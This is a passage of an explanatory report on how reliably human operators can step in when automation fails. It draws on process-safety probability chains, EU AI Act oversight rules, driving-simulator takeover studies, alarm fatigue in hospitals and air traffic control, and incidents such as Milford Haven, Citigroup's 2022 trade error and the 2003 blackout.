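But if the analyst also gives this crew "expansive" time, the combined factor drops from 500 to 5, and the chance of failure to about 5%. That is hard to believe, because more time helps a crew that is still searching for an explanation but may do little for one that has already settled on a wrong explanation because the displays support it. In this calculation, extra time can offset a misleading panel, so an analyst who trusts the result could approve a design without requiring the panel to be fixed.

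### Credit for responding to an alarm

In *layers-of-protection analysis*, engineers at process plants such as refineries estimate how often an event that could start an accident will happen, then multiply that by the chance that each safeguard fails to stop it. An operator who responds to an alarm can be one of those safeguards. The analysis can also include an operator's mistake as the event that starts the accident. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Integrate people into process safety* (2026) notes that IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in such plants, requires engineers to include the operator's role when they design, analyse and validate these systems.

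An invented example shows how much an estimated accident rate can depend on the operator. Cooling fails once in ten years, a relief system fails to cope one time in a hundred, and the engineers assume that the operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten. Multiplying the three gives one accident in 10,000 years. If nobody could respond in time, the estimate would be one in 1,000 years. Engineers who can't show that the operator will have enough time have to reduce the risk tenfold some other way, usually by paying for more equipment.

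The operator's layer must also be independent of whatever started the accident. If the failed cooling controller and the alarm use the same sensor, a false reading can cause the problem and keep the alarm silent. The operator then gets no warning, and the engineers have counted a safeguard that doesn't exist. An operator whose own mistake started the accident isn't independent either, because someone who has misunderstood the plant is poorly placed to notice the error.

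### A worked chain of probabilities

A failure rate of one in ten may sound modest, but it is harder to achieve than it looks. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the alarm works with probability 0.99, the operator notices it with probability 0.9, diagnoses the problem in time with probability 0.8, and then acts successfully with probability 0.95. The chance that the whole intervention succeeds is:

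*0.99 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 0.68*

The operator fails about one time in three, even though no single step has an alarming failure rate. For four equally reliable steps to all succeed nine times out of ten, each would have to succeed more than 97% of the time. In the cooling example, increasing the operator's failure rate from one in ten to one in three raises the accident rate from one in 10,000 years to about one in 3,100.

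If the invented crew from the diagnosis curve has a window of 22 minutes from the alarm, and the action and the plant's response take 4 of them, 18 minutes remain for diagnosis. The formula then gives the 0.8 used above. The table shows what happens as the window shrinks and the other three probabilities stay fixed.

| Window | Left for diagnosis | Diagnosed in time | Intervention succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
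| 11 minutes | 7 minutes | 0.31 | 26% |
| 22 minutes | 18 minutes | 0.80 | 68% |
| 44 minutes | 40 minutes | 0.98 | 83% |

Halving the window cuts the operator's chance of success by more than half. The valve still takes as long to close, so the time for thinking falls from 18 minutes to 7. Doubling the window helps much less. Even with unlimited time, the chance of success would not exceed about 85%, because the operator would still miss some alarms and carry out some actions wrongly. Designers should therefore try to lengthen a short window, but improving the alarm would help more if the window is already long.

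These figures probably make the shorter window look better than it is, since an operator with less time is also likely to notice and act less reliably. Measured takeover times would be a better basis than invented ones, provided the people in the experiments resemble the people on shift.

Multiplying the four numbers is correct only if each one is the chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. Analysts who take the numbers from separate sources assume that one step does not affect the next, but all the steps must fit within the same available time. If the operator takes five minutes to notice the alarm, only 13 minutes remain for diagnosis, and the chance of finishing drops from 80% to about 65%.

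Steps can also fail for the same reason, such as tiredness or a flood of other alarms. If most missed alarms and most late diagnoses happen on the same bad nights, the average rate of overall success may be higher than the product of the individual success rates. But that average is misleading, because the operator does well on ordinary nights and badly on the nights when the plant is in most trouble.

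Assuming that two people's errors are independent overstates the protection a backup gives. Two operators who each miss an alarm one time in ten would both miss it one time in a hundred if their failures were unrelated. SPAR-H corrects for this. According to Kelly and Boring, analysts who judge the dependence to be high set the second person's chance of failure at (1 + *p*) / 2, where *p* is the chance without dependence. With *p* at 0.1 this comes to 0.55, and both operators miss the alarm about one time in eighteen. If the same crew makes two attempts close together in time, in the same place and with no new information, the worksheet treats the second as certain to fail once the first has failed. A colleague at the next desk reading the same misleading panel adds little protection, and less than one with a separate source of information.

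### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight but does not specify how much time people must be given to step in. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, including by overriding or stopping them. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in running critical infrastructure such as electricity supply and road traffic.

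The article sets no minimum time for a person to intervene and no success rate for developers to demonstrate. In the NRC's terms, it does not specify whether the intervention has to be feasible or reliable. A control room could have a working stop button and an operator with the authority to press it, and the fault could still cause damage before the operator understood it. The word "effectively" gives a regulator grounds to object to such a design, but the regulator would have to compare the time available with the time required to support the objection.

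The duty does not apply yet because a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed it. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers critical infrastructure, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* had already listed Article 14 among the duties the proposal would postpone. For high-risk AI in products covered by the EU's product-safety laws, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One stated reason for the delay was that the technical standards supporting the Act were not ready. Those standards could still require developers to time real operators and show how often they succeed.

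## Experiments on taking over from automation

Most experiments on takeovers involve cars. A participant sits in a driving simulator while the automation drives. When a situation arises that the automation cannot handle, a computer records how long the participant takes to brake or steer, which researchers call the *takeover time*. They compare it with the *time budget*, which is how long the car has before it hits something or reaches the limit of what its automation can do. The time budget is the driver's intervention window, and in most experiments it starts with a warning.

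The driver's job depends on the level of automation. A Level 2 car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. In a Level 3 car, the driver may read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request, usually a sound and a message on a display.

### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Nearly all used simulators, and only five used a real car. The mean of the 520 average takeover times was 2.72 seconds, and the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The highest came from an experiment in which drivers had a 60-second countdown and so no reason to hurry. In another, where participants only had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign, the average was 0.87 seconds.

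Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiment, which isolates the effect of a single change. On average, the changes had these effects:

| Change | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something else, with hands free | +0.29 s |
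| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Having a takeover request at all | −0.58 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of request each come from five or fewer experiments. Age made no consistent difference, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people of about seventy. The delay from a handheld device probably comes mostly from moving the arms back to the driving position, which took drivers in one experiment longer than perceiving and understanding the warning.

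To explain why drivers with more time took longer, Zhang and colleagues distinguish how fast people can act from how fast they think they need to. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take over. A 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues shows the same pattern. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) includes that experiment in its review of 100 articles. The last column below is the difference between the other two.

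| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

The drivers with the shortest warning took over fastest, but on average they had less than a second left to deal with the hazard. A low average takeover time can mean that drivers had too little time, so it doesn't prove that people make a good backup.

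### Why the mean misleads

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied how drivers take control of an automated car when there is no emergency. Twenty-six people in a simulator either read a newspaper or monitored the car until it asked them to take control. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the simulated speed was 70 mph and the requests came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. Those reading the newspaper were slower, and their times varied more.

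The 25.7 seconds was recorded when nobody was in a hurry, so it doesn't show that anyone would need that long in an emergency. It matters more for planned handovers, such as leaving a motorway. Eriksson warned that a lead time taken from studies of emergencies, say seven seconds, could make drivers swerve or brake harshly when there was no need. Stanton advised designers to accommodate the whole range of times instead of the mean or median.

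Even in urgent situations, takeover times have a long tail, because nobody can react in much less than a second but a slow driver can take almost any length of time. Liang and colleagues list a mean of 3.32 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.44, for one group of young drivers who had no other task and had to take over urgently in medium traffic. If their times followed the same kind of curve that risk analysts use for control-room crews, 42% of drivers would still not have taken over after 3.32 seconds, 12% after 5 seconds and about 2% after 7 seconds, a common time budget in these experiments. The assumed curve is least certain at the slow end, which matters most for safety.

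The published averages also leave out some of the worst cases, because a driver who never reacts has no takeover time. If 19 drivers respond in two seconds and the twentieth hits the obstacle without reacting, the average is still two seconds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the averages too low. They found that takeover times varied more in conditions with slower averages, so an average does give some information about drivers who respond slowly. But they decline to say how much time would be safe, because crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

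### Touching the wheel and regaining control

Researchers disagree on when a takeover ends. The international standard defines the end as the start of manual driving. Liang and colleagues explain that some experimenters date this from when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button, while others wait for the first deliberate input, typically turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. Liang and colleagues prefer the second definition. Studies they cite found that the time people take to get their hands and feet ready varies little between situations, perhaps because the movement is partly a reflex. A hand on the wheel is therefore poor evidence that the driver has understood the problem.

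The stricter definition marks only when the driver begins to respond, and that response may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues mention several experiments in which drivers under time pressure or a heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. This may be partly because drivers who have not been steering lose the usual link between where they look and how they move the wheel. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* cites an obstacle-avoidance experiment by Navarro and colleagues that compared automatic steering with manual driving. Drivers looked ahead more often while the steering was automatic. After taking over, they deviated further sideways and came closer to a collision.

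Takeover time also leaves out how long the car takes to respond. At 70 mph, a car travels about 85 metres during the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. It then needs roughly four more seconds to stop, even with hard braking on a dry road. If stopping were the only way to avoid the obstacle, an average driver would use nearly all of a seven-second budget.

### Watching the obstacle and still hitting it

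A Level 2 car may not give drivers a takeover request, because its sensors can fail to recognise a hazard. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) at Volvo Cars examined this problem in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) looked more closely at the 76 drivers in two of the experiments.

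These drivers sat in a real Volvo that followed another car for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. The researchers used a "Wizard of Oz" set-up, in which a person secretly acts as the machine, with a safety driver in the back seat. They told participants to supervise the automation and intervene whenever necessary, and gave examples of what it could not handle, including objects in the lane. Sixty participants received this information as classroom training and sixteen in writing. Anyone who looked away too long or too often got a reminder.

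After half an hour, they came to a garbage bag or a stationary inflatable car in their lane. The object first came into view about 11 seconds before they would reach it, and the car in front hid it again about three seconds later. When they were about three seconds from the object, the car in front swerved out of the lane. The test car did not brake or give a warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. The researchers had required 30 of the 76 to keep their hands on the wheel, but this did not change how drivers responded, and crash rates were similar in both groups. Some of the drivers who crashed never put their hands on the wheel.

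The drivers who crashed had seen the object, but 77% said afterwards that they had recognised the need to act too late or not at all, and 95% said they had expected the automation to act. This expectation does not fully explain the crashes, because 74% of the drivers who avoided the object had also expected the automation to act or had been unsure whether it would. Many of them must have stopped waiting for the car to act while they still had time to steer.

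Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. But the researchers asked about trust after the event, so a driver who had just hit something without steering may have concluded that they must have trusted the car. Also, not all 21 drivers were attentive throughout. An analysis by Tivesten and colleagues found that 70% of those who crashed had spent little of the preceding half-hour looking at the road ahead. Looking at the object just before the crash may not have made up for this.

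Fifty-five drivers avoided the object, so most people had enough time to react. But more than a quarter crashed despite instructions and reminders that many owners of such cars never get. After a similar crash, it might be accurate for an investigator to write that the driver "failed to supervise" the automation, but replacing that driver would leave much of the risk. Victor and colleagues concluded that a car should either not depend on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that it needs an active driver.

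### Expecting the failure

If some drivers crash because they expect the car to cope, warning them about particular failures should help. DeGuzman (2019), in *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, trained 16 drivers to identify failures they could predict from the situation. When such a failure was coming, they changed how they monitored the road, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than when the failure was unpredictable. The study was small, and the drivers had been trained on the predictable failures they then met. It is less clear how to train someone for a failure that the designers did not foresee.

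Drivers in many takeover experiments also perform better than they would in ordinary driving because they expect to have to take over. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over, and 92 of the 129 experiments put the same participants through more than one condition. Someone whose car fails once a year is more like a participant on the first trial than on the fifth. In the Eriksson and Stanton experiment, some participants were slow even though they received a request to take over every minute or so.

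People's expectations also depend on what kind of machine they think they are working with. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* describes an experiment by Demir and colleagues in which teams of three used a simulated drone to photograph targets. One member of each team was a researcher's accomplice posing as an autonomous system. In some cases the display stopped showing location information, and the two participants worked around this by telling each other what they knew. In others the supposed autonomous system misunderstood what they wanted. Teams overcame this only by badgering it until it complied, and many gave up and moved on without a photograph. Some participants thought they must be at fault because an artificial intelligence ought to know the task better than a beginner. An operator who believes this is unlikely to override a machine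 that is wrong.

### The lumberjack dispute

Wickens and colleagues illustrate the lumberjack effect with software that helps surgeons find their way during an operation. Surgeons using a highly automated version should do better than those using a simpler one when the software is right, but worse when it is wrong.

In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues tested the claim by pooling 18 studies. Each study compared different degrees of automation and measured how well people did the automated task, along with either how they performed when the automation unexpectedly failed or how well they understood the situation beforehand. As predicted, more automation went with better routine performance and a lower workload, but also with worse performance after a failure and poorer awareness of the situation.

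Jamieson and Skraaning objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that only four of the 18 studies had used anyone other than students. One of these gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Another tested air traffic controllers and found that the degree of automation had no effect on any of six measures, including performance after a return to manual control. They accepted that the findings of the 18 studies could guide the design of simple work environments, but saw little support for applying them to complex ones. Their own evidence was also limited, because only the air traffic controller study in their comparison gave a result for performance after a return to manual control.

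Jamieson and Skraaning reported their own experiment in 2019, with professional operators in a simulated nuclear plant. Crews tested the plant's pressure relief system, following the procedures either manually or with one of three levels of help from a computerised procedure system. A valve then failed to close. Crews with more automation did not handle the failure significantly worse, and their awareness of the situation improved on the researchers' measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the results did not support the lumberjack model and that the model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

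Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the model properly. Their most important objection is that the procedure system kept working when the valve stuck, and a system that helps crews manage faults might well improve their response to a stuck valve. A proper test would have had the procedure system recommend a wrong step or suddenly stop working. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether automation helped in normal conditions and did harm after a failure.

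The reply also criticises the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were in a given state of the plant. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators rated themselves as more out of the loop as automation increased, as the model predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings little weight because performance had not declined.

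Wickens and colleagues also questioned the experiment's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect. Each condition had eight crews. As a rough guide, a simple comparison of the same eight crews under two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is large, about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. A smaller decline after failures could still matter in a power station, but an experiment of this size would probably miss it.

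The objection about the valve limits what the experiment can establish, but the experiment still has some use because control-room crews do have to catch stuck valves, as at Three Mile Island. The result is some evidence that procedure software doesn't make crews much worse at this when it keeps working, but it doesn't show how crews do when the software misleads them. The two sides were partly arguing about different failures, which is one reason the definition of automation failure matters.

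Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that anyone can rank complex systems by how automated they are, an objection that a better experiment would not resolve. A US aviation working group found that several airlines had started with fixed levels of automation and later revised their policies. Pilots can use the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in different combinations, which have no simple order from least to most automated. If nobody can say which of two cockpits is more automated, the lumberjack model can't be used to predict which crew will cope better with a failure.

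The effect therefore has reasonable support in simple laboratory tasks, but whether it holds for professionals in complex workplaces is still an open question, as Wickens and colleagues also say. Designers can still take the possibility seriously, because a few simulator sessions in which the automation gives wrong advice would cost much less than an accident.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

The newest research has changed the advice to car designers more than the estimates of takeover time. The review by Liang and colleagues, published in June 2026, covers articles up to 2025 and still cites the 2.72-second average from 2019. Its main conclusion is that no fixed time budget can suit every driver and situation. Recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds across the experiments it compared, partly because researchers tested different situations and judged success differently. Some looked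 for the safest budget, while others also considered efficiency or drivers' comfort.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should estimate how long its driver will need and then add a buffer:

*time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer*

Across the experiments compared, the recommended time budgets left drivers an average buffer of 6.00 seconds beyond the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Most of the recommended time was therefore for what drivers do after their first input. A longer buffer is not always better, because drivers may dismiss a very early request to take over as a false alarm.

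An adaptive budget would require the car to predict the takeover time before issuing the request. Sensors can already detect whether the driver's hands and feet are ready, but measurements of the driver's mental state are much less reliable. The budget also cannot exceed the time between the car detecting a hazard and reaching it. It would not have helped the drivers on Volvo's test track, because the automation never detected the object and so would not have issued a request.

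### What a laboratory can and cannot show

An experimenter can put 76 people in front of the same obstacle, each with three seconds left to avoid it, and count how many succeed. This gives investigators a benchmark for judging an operator's conduct, which they can't get from a single accident. The benchmark helps them distinguish an unusual lapse from a common one, though it doesn't settle what a particular driver could have done.

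The times themselves are less dependable. Participants expect something to happen, as control-room crews do in an examination, and this probably makes them faster. They also know that a simulated crash cannot hurt them, which may make them slower. Zhang and colleagues think simulator studies may correctly show whether a condition speeds drivers up or slows them down even when the number of seconds is wrong. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers. That is less than half the average in the earlier meta-analysis. If the people at the wheel were test drivers watching for faults, the average would be a poor guide to how quickly ordinary owners take over.

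Rare failures to respond are especially hard to study because many of the experiments had only about 20 participants. If one driver in a hundred reacts too late, about four in five experiments with 20 drivers will include no such driver. Even if every driver in a study of this size responds in time, the true failure rate could still be too high for any car maker to accept.

The sessions are also too short to test Bainbridge's argument that skills fade over years. Half an hour of good automation was enough to make some drivers on the Volvo track wait for help that never came, but they had probably driven manually that same week. An operator who sees one controller failure in five years has had far longer to get out of practice. To measure the effect of lost practice, researchers would have to compare how equally trained operators handle an unexpected failure after different lengths of time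 without manual control.

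## False alarms, alarm floods and silent alarms

The drivers who hit the obstacle on Volvo's test track had no warning, but fallback operators in hospitals and control rooms often get more alarms than they can act on, most of which turn out not to matter. When an alarm sounded and nobody responded, investigators can't tell whether this was a lapse without knowing how often that alarm had been right in the past.

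### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitoring system checks a machine at regular intervals and a fault is present in 1 check in 1,000. The alarm catches 99% of faults and sounds falsely in 1% of healthy checks. In 100,000 checks there will be 100 faults, and the alarm will catch 99 of them. There will also be 99,900 healthy checks, and 999 of these will set off a false alarm. The operator therefore hears 1,098 alarms, of which only 99, or about 9%, are true. As a formula:

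*share of alarms that are true = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)*

Here *p* is the share of checks in which a fault is present (the base rate), *d* is the share of faults that the alarm catches, and *f* is the share of healthy checks in which it sounds anyway. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

| Case | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| The alarm as described | 9% |
| It catches every fault | 9% |
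| It sounds falsely in 0.1% of healthy checks instead of 1% | 50% |
| Faults are ten times rarer | 1% |

Catching more faults makes almost no difference, because nearly all the alarms come from checks on a healthy machine. If engineers make the machine more reliable without changing the alarm, a larger share of its alarms will be false (last row).

An operator who spent five minutes on each of the 1,098 alarms would spend about 83 hours on false ones. On average, responding is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents when an alarm is true is more than about 11 times the burden of each response. A fault that could kill someone clearly meets that condition, so the operator should respond even though the alarm is usually false. For a minor fault, or one that usually clears by itself, ignoring most alarms can be reasonable. Many operators do something in between, such as glancing at another reading,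 finishing their current task first or waiting to see whether the alarm stops. These habits save time on most days, but when an alarm is true they use up part of the intervention window.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while an alert helped them watch for other aircraft. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied with the alerts less and tracked better. Ignoring a poor alert probably left them more attention for tracking.

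### Hospital monitors

Some of the best measurements of alarms in use come from hospitals. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, which is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

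Four nurse scientists then used heart tracings and other recordings, such as blood pressure, to judge whether 12,671 alarms for dangerous heart rhythms were true. They found that 88.8% were false. One patient accounted for 45% of the alarms they judged, so the percentage might have been quite different in another month. The signal was weak in most of this patient's tracings, but one was strong enough, and Drew and colleagues think the software could have avoided the problem by using all the tracings.

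Even a true alarm may need no response. Leaving out one patient whose implanted device corrected the rhythm each time, there were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes fatal rhythm. Only 12 episodes lasted the 30 seconds after which guidelines call for drug treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, but a nurse who assumed that any one of the roughly 3,500 alarms of this type was unimportant would have been right about 299 times in 300.

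*Alarm fatigue* means responding to alarms more slowly, or not at all, after many that needed no action. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues looked for it in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015) by filming 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. Of the alarms for clinical conditions, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on an ordinary ward needed no action. The researchers timed how long nurses took to look in on a patient when a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room. They grouped these times by how many alarms needing no action the same patient's equipment had produced in the previous two hours.

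| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, both quick and slow responses became slower as needless alarms increased. On the ward, the typical response hardly changed, but the slowest became much slower. The pattern fits alarm fatigue, but Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to rule out other explanations, such as workload. A busy nurse may face more alarms and also have less time to answer each one. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), later research by Bonafide's group found that responses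 also varied with how long the nurse had been working, how ill the patient was, the number of patients per nurse, and fatigue.

*Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses at a German university hospital in 2024, found no significant difference in reported alarm fatigue between nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. This is only weak evidence against the idea that alarm fatigue simply builds up with exposure, because the sample was small and people may not notice that they are responding more slowly.

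Newer equipment has not solved the problem. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, published in March 2026, reports 565,413 alarms from blood oxygen and pulse monitors in a Kenyan newborn unit. Of these, 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. Delaying each alarm by 30 seconds would eliminate most of them, but staff would also learn of real emergencies 30 seconds later. Some of the short alarms may have stopped because somebody acted.

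### Air traffic controllers and the "cry wolf" effect

Air traffic controllers also work with frequent false alerts, but researchers who looked for the same effect did not find it. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar and alert data from 495 US *conflict alerts*, which warn a controller that two aircraft may come too close together. The researchers expected a "cry wolf" effect, in which controllers who receive many false alerts respond late to true ones or not at all.

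Forty-five per cent of the alerts were false, with a range of 28% to 58%. Controllers in centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers responded later. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a companion analysis of five facilities, also found that aircraft came too close together no more often where false alerts were more common. Five facilities are too few to detect a small effect, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that false alarms always slow people down.

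One explanation is that controllers can watch the aircraft on radar and judge a conflict for themselves, so they don't have to rely on the alert alone. A nurse in the corridor at the children's hospital received a text message with a room number and the word "monitor", and had to walk to the room to learn more. The controllers' results also suggest that independent information matters. When a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers depended more on the system to point it out, but complied less with its alerts.

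Alerts in the American centres were also true more than half the time, compared with about one in eight in the children's intensive care unit and one in a hundred on the ward. People have much less reason to make a habit of ignoring alarms when most of them are true. In addition, Bonafide and colleagues compared busy periods with quiet ones, while the air traffic researchers compared whole facilities, where local habits and traffic could hide an effect on individuals.

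Some controllers have far less reliable alerts than these. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) covers 11 months of conflict alerts in West African upper airspace. Experts classified 313 of the 315 alerts as false. Controllers who learn from experience that more than 99% of alerts are false have good reason to discount them, so the American finding may not hold there.

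The estimated share of useless alerts can also depend on how researchers define them. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for American aircraft in cruising flight were a nuisance, based on how long the alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded. This method may count an alert as a nuisance when a controller wrongly did not respond to it. Judging alerts by the aircraft's actual paths avoids this problem.

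### The flood at Milford Haven

The best-known alarm benchmarks for industrial control rooms come from EEMUA 191, a guide first published in 1999 by a British association of companies that own and run industrial plants. Under the guide, fewer than one alarm every ten minutes in steady running is very likely to be acceptable, one every five minutes is manageable, and more than one a minute is very likely unacceptable. After a major upset, an operator should be able to manage up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes. More than 100 is excessive, and the operator will probably stop using the alarm system. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off within the first few minutes of the accident.

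These benchmarks measure how often alarms occur, not whether they are correct. A San Francisco nurse with two patients would have had an audible alarm about every four minutes, which is close to the "manageable" rate, though most of the rhythm alarms were false. The West African controllers together had less than one conflict alert a day, which would satisfy any limit on the number of alarms.

The Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales had an alarm flood on 24 July 1994, after a thunderstorm disturbed the whole site. According to *Explosion et incendies*, by the Belgian government's Direction risques chimiques, staff shut down all but one unit that morning. In the remaining unit, a low-level alarm caused several valves to close. One of them stayed shut when the level recovered, although the control room display showed it as open. Liquid then overfilled several columns and vessels. A few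 hours after the trouble in the unit began, hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

Investigators from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found that the operators had received 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes. That is one every two or three seconds, about two and a half times the rate that EEMUA later called excessive. If reading and understanding an alarm takes ten seconds, one person would need 46 minutes to get through them all, not counting time to respond.

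The alarm flood explains why the operators could do little at the end, but not why they had failed to find the closed valve in the hours before, when they still had time to intervene. The Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists control panel graphics that gave no overview of the process, poorly maintained instruments, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. To recognise the problem, operators had to see that liquid was entering part of the plant faster than it was leaving. During those hours, a display comparing the two flows would have helped more than a shorter list of alarms.

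The explosion injured 26 people and the fires burned for two days. According to Process Engineering's *Lightning strike leads to fines* (2000), the two companies that owned the refinery pleaded guilty to four charges and paid almost £200,000 in fines for failing to ensure that their safety systems were adequate and working. The lessons published by IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, include limiting alarms to the number the control board operator can effectively monitor.

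### Citigroup's 711 warnings

An alarm flood can also appear in a single window. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for the dollar value. This created an order to sell 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

The trader checked the size of the order, but in a field that depended on an outside price feed. The feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1. Multiplied by 58 million units, this gave −58,000,000, which looked like the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

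A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were soft blocks, which a trader could override, and 65 were hard blocks, which a trader could not. The warning about the total size of the order might have been the most useful one. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), it was at the bottom of the list and contained no figure, because the software lacked the market data to calculate it. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down.

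The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), a second pop-up then asked the trader to confirm the rest and showed its total value, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The trader clicked "OK". The trader therefore had a usable warning. Many of the 711 messages also concerned single stocks worth more than $50 million. Even one such message was a sign that something was wrong, because the intended basket was worth $58 million and spread over hundreds of stocks.

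An algorithm began selling the shares in small amounts at 08:56. Two other teams should have been watching. One was covering for absent colleagues and did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. The other team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team raised the matter by email at 09:31. The trader had already cancelled the remaining orders at 09:10, after noticing a strange figure in a separate risk system. The bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million.

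Both regulators acknowledged the typing mistake but directed their criticism at the bank, which they fined about £61.6 million in total. The Financial Conduct Authority called the pop-up "poorly designed". Its strongest evidence was that Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, and that the same block in London would have cancelled the whole order. The bank added one in London eleven days after the incident. A hard block is a better fix than telling traders to read more carefully, because it works even when someone clicks through the warnings out of habit.

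### Silence in the 2003 blackout

False alarms make people less willing to act when an alarm sounds. An alarm that fails silently is dangerous because people reasonably take silence to mean that all is well. If the alarm in the earlier calculation is working and quiet, the chance that a fault is present is only about 1 in 99,000. If it has stopped working, its silence carries no information and the chance goes back to 1 in 1,000, but the operator cannot tell from the silence which case applies.

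The joint US-Canadian task force that investigated the blackout of 14 August 2003 found that the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stopped working shortly after 14:14. The control-room operators did not know. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of the company's high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and switched off. Each loss should have set off an alarm, but the operators received none. People at other organisations phoned to report signs of trouble, but the operators gave more weight to their own screens, which appeared normal. The company's computer staff restarted the servers after they failed, but did not discuss the loss of alarms with the operators.

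Shortly after 16:05 another major line failed, and the disturbance spread beyond the operators' control. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The task force concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before this line failed could have prevented the blackout. The operators had about an hour after the first line was lost to do this, but they lacked a reason to. Since they never received the alarms, an investigator could not fairly ask why they failed to respond to them, but could fairly ask why they discounted the phone calls.

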